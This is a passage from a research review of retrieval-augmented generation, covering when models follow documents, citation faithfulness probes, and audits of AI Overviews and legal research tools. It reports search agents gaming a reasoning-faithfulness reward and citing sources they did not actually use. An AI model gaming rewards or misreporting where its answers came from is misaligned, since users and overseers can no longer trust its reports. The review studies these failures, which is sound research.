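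Removing the key fact exposed a similar problem. For 35 of the 39 models, answering when they should have abstained was a more common error than abstaining when they should have answered. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, Gemma 4 answered 23.0% of the questions whose passages lacked the key fact. Qwen3.6 answered 27.9% with reasoning off and 56.6% with it on. But reasoning lowered the rate for the smaller Qwen3.5 9B from 32.1% to 17.3%.

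Zhang and colleagues also showed how training can teach a model the wrong cue for abstaining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-step questions with sufficient passages and single-step questions with insufficient ones. The model learned to judge by the type of question, answering 63.4% of the multi-step questions whose passages lacked the key fact and refusing 61.7% of the single-step questions whose passages contained it. When every training question appeared with both sufficient and insufficient passages, the share of multi-step questions that the model handled correctly in both cases rose from 30% to 61%.

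### When following the document is a mistake

When an edited document in FaithEval says that wood is magnetic, a reader that gives this as the reason branches float has used the document but misinformed its user. A reader that correctly answers that wood is buoyant scores zero. The test still measures whether the reader uses the document, but a high score is desirable only if the document deserves more trust than what the model learned in training.

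A simple model makes the condition explicit. Let d be the chance that the document is right and m the chance that the model's memory is right, and suppose that the two make errors independently. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, then

chance that the document is the right one = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

If documents are right 95% of the time and the model's memory 90%, and their errors are independent, then when only one of them is right, it is the document 68% of the time (0.095 / 0.140). If documents are right only 80% of the time, this falls to 31%. Following the document is the better policy whenever documents are right more often than memory.

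The reliability of the documents and of the model's memory both vary from question to question. A shop's own price list is far more reliable than a model's memory of last year's prices, but an anonymous web page that contradicts basic physics is far less reliable than what the model learned in training. No single rate of following documents can be right for both cases. A firm that searches only its own current files might reasonably want a reader that follows them nearly always. An agent that searches the open web needs a reader that sometimes rejects what it retrieves, because anyone can publish a false page.

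Even the T5 readers from 2021 resisted some absurd edits. Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, such as an organization where a date belonged. When they replaced a number or date with text, the readers kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to those in training. The team suggests that this may give some protection against planted misinformation. However, the same readers often accepted plausible substitutes, which a competent attacker would use.

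Zhang and colleagues count a right answer as "internal knowledge leakage" if the passage doesn't support it. This agrees with the strict rule of von Däniken and colleagues rather than with Joren and colleagues.

### Choosing between memory and documents

Neither source is always better, so some methods try to choose the better one for each question. TrustMargin, the rule by Xu and colleagues, picks between a model's answers with and without documents. It improved results for all three Llama models they tested. With the 3-billion-parameter version, retrieval lowered the average F1 score from 31.6 to 27.7, and choosing between the two answers raised it to 35.5. The rule can't help when both answers are wrong.

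Xu and colleagues call the threshold of −1.5 conservative, but a negative threshold is easier to pass than zero. It probably has to be negative because the score's first part, the memory term, compares the two answers given the question alone, and the model chose the direct answer when it had only the question.

The memory term could cause trouble where retrieval matters most. Suppose a legislature has amended a law, but the model has strongly memorized the old version. If the memory term is −4 and the evidence term, which counts half, is 3, the total is −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, and the system gives the outdated answer. The evidence term would have to exceed 8 to reverse it. The rule has no information about a document's date or reliability, so it can detect a conflict between the document and the model's memory, but not whether the memory is out of date. Neither of its two test sets was designed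 to measure this problem.

Other methods train the reader to favour the documents in general. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers and for reasoning that a separate model judged to be entailed by the evidence. On multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that had strong support in the evidence rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. However, a model could earn the same reward by picking an answer from memory and then writing reasoning to match the evidence. Only changing the evidence could show whether training made the model rely on it more when choosing an answer.

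A system can also report the disagreement instead of choosing one answer. FaithEval rewards this when two documents conflict, and a system that already generates an answer from memory could do the same when that answer conflicts with its documents. The user would then see both dates for the bridge and could check them.

### When one correct fact is added

Researchers can also add true facts to the prompt. Lathkar (2026) reports in *Anchored Confabulation* that one correct fact can make a reader more confident in its wrong answers before further facts correct them. The test used 160 three-step Musique questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main reader. For a question like the earlier one about Satyo Husodo's birth country, the added facts would be Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. The reader received the usual retrieved passages plus none, one, two or all three facts.

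The study's score is the chance that the reader sounds more confident on a question that ordinary retrieval handles badly than on one it handles well. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell the two kinds of question apart, and a higher score means that the reader tends to sound more confident where its answers are less reliable. A question counted as badly handled if a second system, which searched a graph of extracted facts, had a higher F1 score on it than ordinary retrieval did. A program estimated confidence from the wording, rating answers with fewer hedges and more names as more confident.

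| Facts added | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, no passages | Sonnet 4.6, other confidence measure | Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.616 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.589 | 0.526 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.533 | 0.583 |

Adding one confirmed fact raised Sonnet's score from 0.613 to 0.656 when the model had passages, but lowered it from 0.594 to 0.534 when it had none. Lathkar concludes that the effect requires both the fact and the passages. On this account, the fact commits the model to a chain of reasoning, the model fills in the remaining steps from memory, and the passages supply details that make the result look well supported.

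If this is right, it matters for search agents, which usually find one link of a chain before the others. But the evidence is weak. The labels for badly handled questions come from the run without added facts and stayed the same in the other runs, so a question still counted as badly handled even if an added fact led the reader to the right answer. The score therefore doesn't directly measure how many confident errors the reader made.

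The rise is also small. With 99 questions in one group and 61 in the other, each score has a margin of error of about 0.09. The reported p-values compare each score with 0.5 rather than with the score before the fact was added. The rise disappears for Sonnet under the other confidence measure and never appears for Llama. Haiku's score peaks at two facts under one measure and at one fact under the other.

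To explain this pattern, Lathkar proposes a law in which confidence peaks once the reader has about a third of the facts in the chain. The law predicts a weaker rise on four-step questions, but the score on those questions fell from 0.672 to 0.649 after one fact. There was also no rise after the first search in a test where GPT-4o searched step by step. The drop at three facts is less surprising than Lathkar suggests, since the answer to the last step of a Musique question is the answer to the whole question.

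In the same study, Sonnet was much less confident with passages than without them. Its average confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.61 on the badly handled questions and from 0.87 to 0.52 on the others. Sonnet's result doesn't fit the suggestion by Joren and colleagues that any context may make a model more confident.

### Looking inside the reader

Altering a document shows whether the answer depended on it, but shows little about how the reader produced the answer. Some researchers therefore examine the calculations inside the model, which requires access to its parameters. In a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, including from a retrieved passage to the answer. Feed-forward blocks then process each position separately, and much of what the model learned in training seems to be stored in them.

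According to Tamo and colleagues' summary of ReDeEP, a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, models give unsupported answers when stored knowledge from the feed-forward blocks dominates the information that attention copies from the documents. This would explain why a model answers "Germany" when the passage contains "Taiwan". If so, strengthening the copying or weakening the contribution of stored knowledge should prevent some of these errors.

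Guo, Lin and colleagues gave a different account in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026). They drew attribution graphs, which map how information flows through a model as it produces an answer. Each point in the graph is a piece of text at one layer of the model, and each link shows how strongly one point contributed to another. To make the contributions add up, they replaced the feed-forward blocks with simpler approximations and froze the attention pattern. The graph can therefore show where information went, but not why the model attended to one passage rather than another.

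They first compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of multi-step questions. The graphs of right answers had longer paths and more links, and depended less on any single point. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. But in this part of the study, the retriever had not necessarily found the evidence, so some of the wrong answers may have been retrieval misses, and a graph may be sparse because the passages contained nothing useful to connect.

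A second test addresses this problem with 667 Musique questions whose prompts always contained both supporting and unhelpful passages. The reader was Llama 3 8B. When it answered correctly, more of the flow stayed within the question, especially in the early layers. For wrong answers, more went directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model often failed because it relied on text that resembled the question before it had fully processed the question.

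They then changed the attention weights while the model was running. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions.

Changing the suspected cause improved the answers, which supports the team's account but doesn't confirm every part of it. The team made all three changes at once, so the gain might come from only one of them. They compared the modified model with an unmodified one, so other changes to attention might have helped as much. They also used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy, so showing that the gain is general would take new questions.

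The two accounts seem to imply opposite remedies. ReDeEP attributes errors to too little influence from the documents, but Guo and colleagues improved accuracy partly by reducing that influence in the early layers. They may be describing different errors. A reader needs to rely more on the document if it keeps a remembered answer despite a clear passage, but if it copies a plausible name from an unhelpful passage, it has relied on the wrong document.

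Guo and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the graph whether an answer was correct. Its accuracy was about 11.5% higher on average than when the same model judged its own answer. Only the program was trained for this task on labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from the training rather than the graphs.

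## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can direct the user to a passage that supports the claim, and it can record where the claim came from. Most evaluations, including those of commercial products, measure only whether the passage supports the claim. That is enough for a user who wants to confirm a date. The claim's origin matters more in fields such as law and medicine, where a user may be unable to judge a long technical document and takes the citation as a sign that the system relied on it.

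In the bridge example, the reader could already give the date without the page it cited, and the page confirmed that date, so the citation was supported but post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues describe a post-rationalized citation that is also unsupported. A reader that can already name the capital of Germany without a source answers "Berlin" and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A user who checks that document would see that it doesn't support the answer, but checking the page in the bridge example would not reveal the post-rationalization.

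### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues derive two necessary conditions from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere, the citation should stay where it is, provided the answer stays the same.

Their planting probe tests the second condition. The model first answers a question with citations. The researchers then copy a few words from a cited statement to the end of a document that the model did not cite for that statement, and run the model again. If the citation moves to the altered document, they take this as a sign of post-rationalization.

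In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him that mentions the role. They then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, which summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

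Wallat and colleagues ran the probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations, using questions from Natural Questions. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These rates cover only the answers that repeated the planted words, which were 63% to 70% of the total. The team did not run a control without planted words.

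### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe and added the control. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had trained from it (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search), so any difference between the four models should come from the later training.

Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets, using five passages from a BM25 search. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. A program took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence and added them to another passage. The model then answered the question again, and the program found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original one and checked which passage it cited.

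The control measures how often the model would cite the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the words went into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate here must be zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and because the models always chose the most probable next token, the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The raw rate therefore equals the attributable rate.

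| Dataset | Base model | 95% interval, base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the three Wikipedia-based datasets, the base model moved 145 of 1,123 citations, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which has web passages and longer answers, but the study can't show which difference matters.

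The control mattered most in a second version, where the words went into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the control rate was 100%, because they had selected these passages for having been cited. The base model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, so the attributable rate was negative, between −10.4 and −21.1 points. Editing the prompt had caused some of the existing citations to disappear, but without the control, the results would have suggested that post-rationalization was widespread. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

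In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. Without the planted words, the four models cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so nearly all of the effect came from the planted words.

The selection problem probably doesn't explain the high rates for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the copied statement itself. Leaving out answers that didn't repeat the words explains only part of the gap. In Khan and Bhuyan's runs without planting, at least 60% of answers contained the four words. Even if every moved citation on Natural Questions came from such answers, the rate among them would be about 23% (14.0 / 0.6), far below 57%. The citation format is a more likely cause, because Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement and so could add the altered document without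 dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan's models could cite only one.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

The three agents were trained to search with reinforcement learning, mainly through rewards for correct final answers. This training produced no detectable improvement in their citations. Search-R1's rate differed from the base model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8, but none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points.

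With samples of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but the study gave them five fixed passages, so training might still affect citations when they search for themselves. Search-R1 also abstained on 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the rates being compared come from partly different questions.

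The result is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on citations. An agent that found the right answer received the same reward even if it cited the wrong passage.

### Whether a moved citation proves the first one unfaithful

The first citation in the Heath Ledger example may well have been faithful, since the model had the right article in its prompt and could have taken the name from it. The probe records what the model cites after the prompt changes, so it is direct evidence only about the second answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words don't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

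Even the second citation may be defensible, because the altered passage now contains words from the claim and the model was instructed to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept that citing the altered passage could count as following this instruction, but they did not check by hand how often that reading fits. It fits poorly when the planted words are a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't include the role, and better when the four words contain the whole answer. The planted words were also always at the end of the passage, so a tendency to cite text in that position could have raised the rates.

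The probe shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation even when a better source is available. This is a good reason not to treat a citation as a record of where the answer came from, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the passage that best supports its answer would ignore the planted words and pass. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate.

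Citations can also shift when the evidence stays the same. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), presenting a document in a structured format instead of prose raised its citation count by 0.5 on average. A model judge classified 48.6% of the citations to the tested documents as citing evidence that other documents also contained. When two documents contain the same fact, the model can correctly cite either, and a shift from one to the other is weak evidence of which one it used.

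### Changing the cited fact

Replacing the fact itself, as in entity substitution, tests more directly where a claim came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify were classed as coming from memory.

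For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 8.2%, or 35 claims. The model attached a citation to all 35, but none of the cited passages contained the claimed number. It also attached citations to 96% of the claims that followed the altered passages, so the presence of a citation did not help distinguish the two groups.

The first version of this test changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage about the Olympics could give the year as 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

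Abbas and colleagues also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce each number without any passages. It did so for 220 claims, but still followed the altered passage for 191 of them. A citation is therefore not necessarily post-rationalized just because the model can produce the answer without the passage.

An automatic support check did no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but they ran the check on altered ones, where the cited text contradicted every claim from memory. The cited passage contained the right number for 96.5% of the other cited claims. Comparing the numbers in each claim and its cited passage would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result mostly shows that the checking model failed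 to detect changed numbers.

The paper's best detector compares the probability the model assigns to a number with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it picked out the one from memory about 79% of the time on average. But claims from memory are rare, so at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The detector is better at detecting whether the model could produce a number without the passages than whether it used them, and it is not accurate enough to warn users about individual citations.

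### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce citations. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied a single sentence as the document. In one run the sentence contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a distractor of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

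They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If copying a component's values makes the model cite when it otherwise would not, that component contributes to citing. They measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

effect = (preference after patching − preference with distractor) / (preference with relevant document − preference with distractor)

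An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it did nothing.

No single component controlled citing. In the early layers, the model linked the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. Changing the internal values at the second mention was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then added to the effect. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

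The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model can cite in parallel with answering, using simple cues such as matching names, regardless of whether it took the answer from the document. This would help explain why planting a name in an irrelevant passage can lead the model to cite it.

The evidence for this account is incomplete. The study did not trace how the model produces the answer, so we don't know how far the two processes overlap. The distractors also limit what the method could find. The two documents had the same form and differed mainly in their names, so name matching was almost the only cue that could separate them. A distractor that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would be a stronger test. The study also covers only one model.

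Changing the strength of these components altered how often the model cited documents. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. But across the full set of simple questions, it also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, so the higher citation rate doesn't show that the model cited more faithfully.

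### Rewarding faithful use of evidence

Several teams now reward readers and search agents for evidence during training. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model judge scores the agent's citations and penalizes irrelevant ones, so the agent can't score well by citing everything it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards answers whose facts have citations and connect to one another. Under either method, a model could still receive the full reward if it answered from memory and then found good sources.

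Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a reward that is closer to a test of use:

reward = log p(statement | only the cited sentences) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and removing them makes it unlikely. On a test of citations in long documents, using this reward to choose among ten sampled citations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the chosen citations instead raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Without a safeguard against citing too much, the model learned during training to cite longer stretches of text, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

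GPT-4o graded these citations by whether they supported the statements, so the gains do not directly show that the model cited what it had used. The reward is also least informative when the model already knows the fact, because removing the cited sentences then barely lowers the statement's probability. Abbas and colleagues used the two ideas behind this reward to detect claims that came from memory. The resulting methods picked the right claim from a pair 59% and 67% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) likewise reports that when the documents overlap with the model's knowledge, existing methods are near chance at telling whether a claim came from the documents or from memory.

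Other methods reward the agent's written reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether an agent's reasoning after each search followed from the retrieved text, and added its judgment to the reward for a correct answer. Averaged over seven datasets, the judged faithfulness of Search-R1's reasoning rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and exact-match accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they instead applied the reasoning reward from the start of training, faithfulness reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%, which they attribute to the agent gaming the reward.

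The same judge supplied both the reward and the faithfulness scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge.

The EvidenceRL method of Tamo and colleagues also rewards support. After training, 61.6% of a 3-billion-parameter model's heart diagnoses were both correct and strongly supported by the evidence, up from 31.8%. Scores from a second, independent grader also improved for all five trained models, by 1 to 16 points. Rewarding only correct answers and valid formatting raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average support score from 45 to 56, and adding the evidence reward raised it to 77. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve support, although Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that it makes citations harder to redirect.

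Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting probe in training, by penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no model judge. But the model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, so a fair evaluation would need a different test, such as changing the fact in the cited passage.

### Evidence that agents retrieve but do not cite

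The studies so far examine the citations a model gives, but a model can also leave out documents that it used. In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues asked agents to explain their answers with citations and compared these with the labelled evidence. Citation recall is the share of all the evidence documents that the agent cites:

citation recall = share of evidence retrieved × share of retrieved evidence cited

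The table gives results with the largest Qwen3 embedding model as the retriever.

| Agent | Evidence retrieved | Retrieved evidence cited | Citation recall | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 77.3% | 61.1% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 73.2% | 59.8% | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.6% | 55.7% | 29.3% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50.8% | 72.1% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-5 left 23% of the evidence it retrieved uncited, and o3 left 40%. Switching the retriever to BM25 changed the share of retrieved evidence that each of the four agents cited by less than 3 percentage points. How much an agent cites therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the retriever.

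Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognize that a retrieved document is useful and worth citing, but an agent may use a document without citing it. For example, one clue in the question about a publication on bread-making is that a co-author taught in West Bengal. An agent could learn the co-author's name from a university page and use it to find the publication. If it then cites only the publication, the university page counts as uncited evidence, although the agent might never have found the answer without it. An agent may also leave out a page that only helped it rule out a wrong candidate, or one that repeats a fact for which it has already cited a source.

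The comparison between gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4 is consistent with this. They retrieved similar shares of the evidence, but gpt-oss cited less of it and answered more questions correctly. It may have used documents it did not cite, or it may have reasoned better. To find out, researchers could run the agent several times with the uncited documents in the collection and several times without them. Repeated runs are necessary because an agent's searches can change from one run to the next.

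## Audits of deployed products

Outside testers can't remove documents from the collection behind ChatGPT or Google Search, and they seldom see everything the retriever returned. They do see the answer and its citations, so they can check whether the cited sources support the answer, but rarely whether the model used those sources to write it. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for such audits that relies only on observation, so it can work with any AI search product.

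Opening the cited pages can still narrow down the cause of an error.

| What the tester finds | Likely fault | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page contradicts the answer | The reader misread the page | Whether the page has changed since |
| The cited page is about something else | The retriever found poor pages, or the reader cited the wrong one | Whether the retriever also found a good page |
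| The cited page supports a false answer | The source is wrong or out of date | Whether the retriever also found a correction |
| The link leads to an error page | The reader invented the link, or the site removed the page | Where the answer came from |

A tester can tell whether the reader misread a page or the page was unsuitable, but usually can't tell whether the retriever missed the right page or the reader ignored it.

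### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that a Gemini model writes above Google's search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into single facts and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. It graded 98,020 claims:

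| Grade | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

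The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Petrova (2026) reported this figure in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, written for the news site PsyPost.

The contradicted claims are the clearest signs of reader errors. A page cited for the Artemis II claim explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so the system had found the right information. The 7.0% are harder to attribute because they may come from the model's training, from pages it retrieved but did not cite, or from Google's own data.

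Some features of the method make the 11.0% too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Pages can also change before the crawler reaches them. In the climate category, only 48% of claims were supported, mainly because overviews gave live weather readings and the cited forecast pages showed new numbers hours or days later. But this category had only 128 overviews, so it probably accounts for less than one percentage point of the 11.0%.

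Other features make the figure too low. In a sample of 100 overviews, Grok failed to extract about one in six of the facts, so it never checked them. It also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. Human annotators reviewed 100 of its grades, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with 98. Grok had overstated the support for the other two claims, which it graded "clearly supported" and "supported in broader terms". If 5% of all the claims in those two rows lacked support, the total would be above 15%, and the check was too small to rule that out.

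More credible sources might not make the claims much better supported, because Xu and colleagues found that credibility and support were largely independent. They also found that nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A tester therefore can't treat those results as a list of what the reader received.

Although 89% of claims were supported, only 41.9% of the same overviews had support for every claim. An average overview has 13 claims, so if unsupported claims fell at random, we would expect about 22% of overviews to be fully supported (0.89 to the power of 13). Unsupported claims therefore cluster in some overviews.

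This difference in counting explains some alarming headlines. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews with short factual questions from SimpleQA. Of 1,609 overviews based on Gemini 3, 91% had the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi counted an overview as fully supported only if every claim in it had support, including details that the question hadn't asked for. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* describes 56% of the accurate answers as ungrounded, but some of those overviews may have had support for the answer itself. About 43% of the correct overviews had full support, close to the 41.9% that Xu and colleagues found with different questions and a different grader.

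Google called Oumi's test flawed because its questions do not resemble real searches, according to TechSpot. TechSpot also reports that Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time in Google's own tests without Search. Oumi's 9% error rate is much lower, which suggests that searching helps, but the two figures come from different tests.

### A medical audit

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' criteria for a good answer to each. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

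HallOumi, a claim-checking model from Oumi, rated 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could compare with a cited page as supported. People who labelled 100 of these statements disagreed with it on 19, including 16 that they found to be supported but it had rated unsupported. After correcting for these errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support (95% interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

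Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, one of their best results. The gap may come partly from the samples, since theirs had only 74 health overviews, all for trending searches, while half of the HealthBench questions were 31 words or longer. It may also come from the units graded, since Grok graded single facts and HallOumi graded whole statements, which can contain several. If each fact independently has a 94.8% chance of support, all three facts in a sentence would be supported about 85% of the time. This explains only part of the gap, so the harder questions and the different grader probably matter too. Support fell slightly as questions became more complex, from 52.2% to 46.3% before the correction.

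GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews by the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. They lost accuracy points mostly for missing content rather than false statements. But for 2,065 questions the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

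Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations: the web pages may be outdated or lack medical consensus, Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. They say they can't tell which is right without comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

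The comparison with uncited overviews is weak evidence that the answers came from memory. Google omitted citations more often for long, complex and high-risk questions, so the cited and uncited overviews answered different questions. An overview without citations may also draw on retrieved pages. The comparison does show that users can't judge an overview's accuracy on these questions by whether it has citations.

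### Legal research tools and a plain chatbot

One audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), compared three legal research products with GPT-4 answering the same questions without documents. The products' makers had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The team wrote or selected 202 questions, registered them publicly in advance, and pasted them into each product between March and May 2024.

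The team graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. A fourth person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers.

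| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter for lawyers. All three products hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it left most questions without a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers it and Westlaw's tool did give were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

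The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but it has its own prompts and processing steps. The products also date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the same companies' current products perform.

The audit is still useful because the graders were legal experts who read the cited cases and could often see what had gone wrong. Some answers misread the case they cited. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the state supreme court decision that struck it down. The retriever had found a document with the right answer, but the reader took its description of the law from the court's account of the facts. Westlaw's tool cited the US Supreme Court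 case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. In another answer, it attributed a policy to a court that had only described it as the defendant's.

Other errors involved both components. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. No retriever could have found the right document, because none exists. The retriever returned an irrelevant case, and the reader wrongly attributed it to Wilgarten.

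Knowing what a collection contains can also help explain a product's errors. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles on legal practice by in-house lawyers, not cases or statutes, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this limit. The other two products had access, in principle, to every document the questions required, so gaps in the collection can't explain their errors. Their retrievers could still have missed relevant documents.

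### News assistants in 2025

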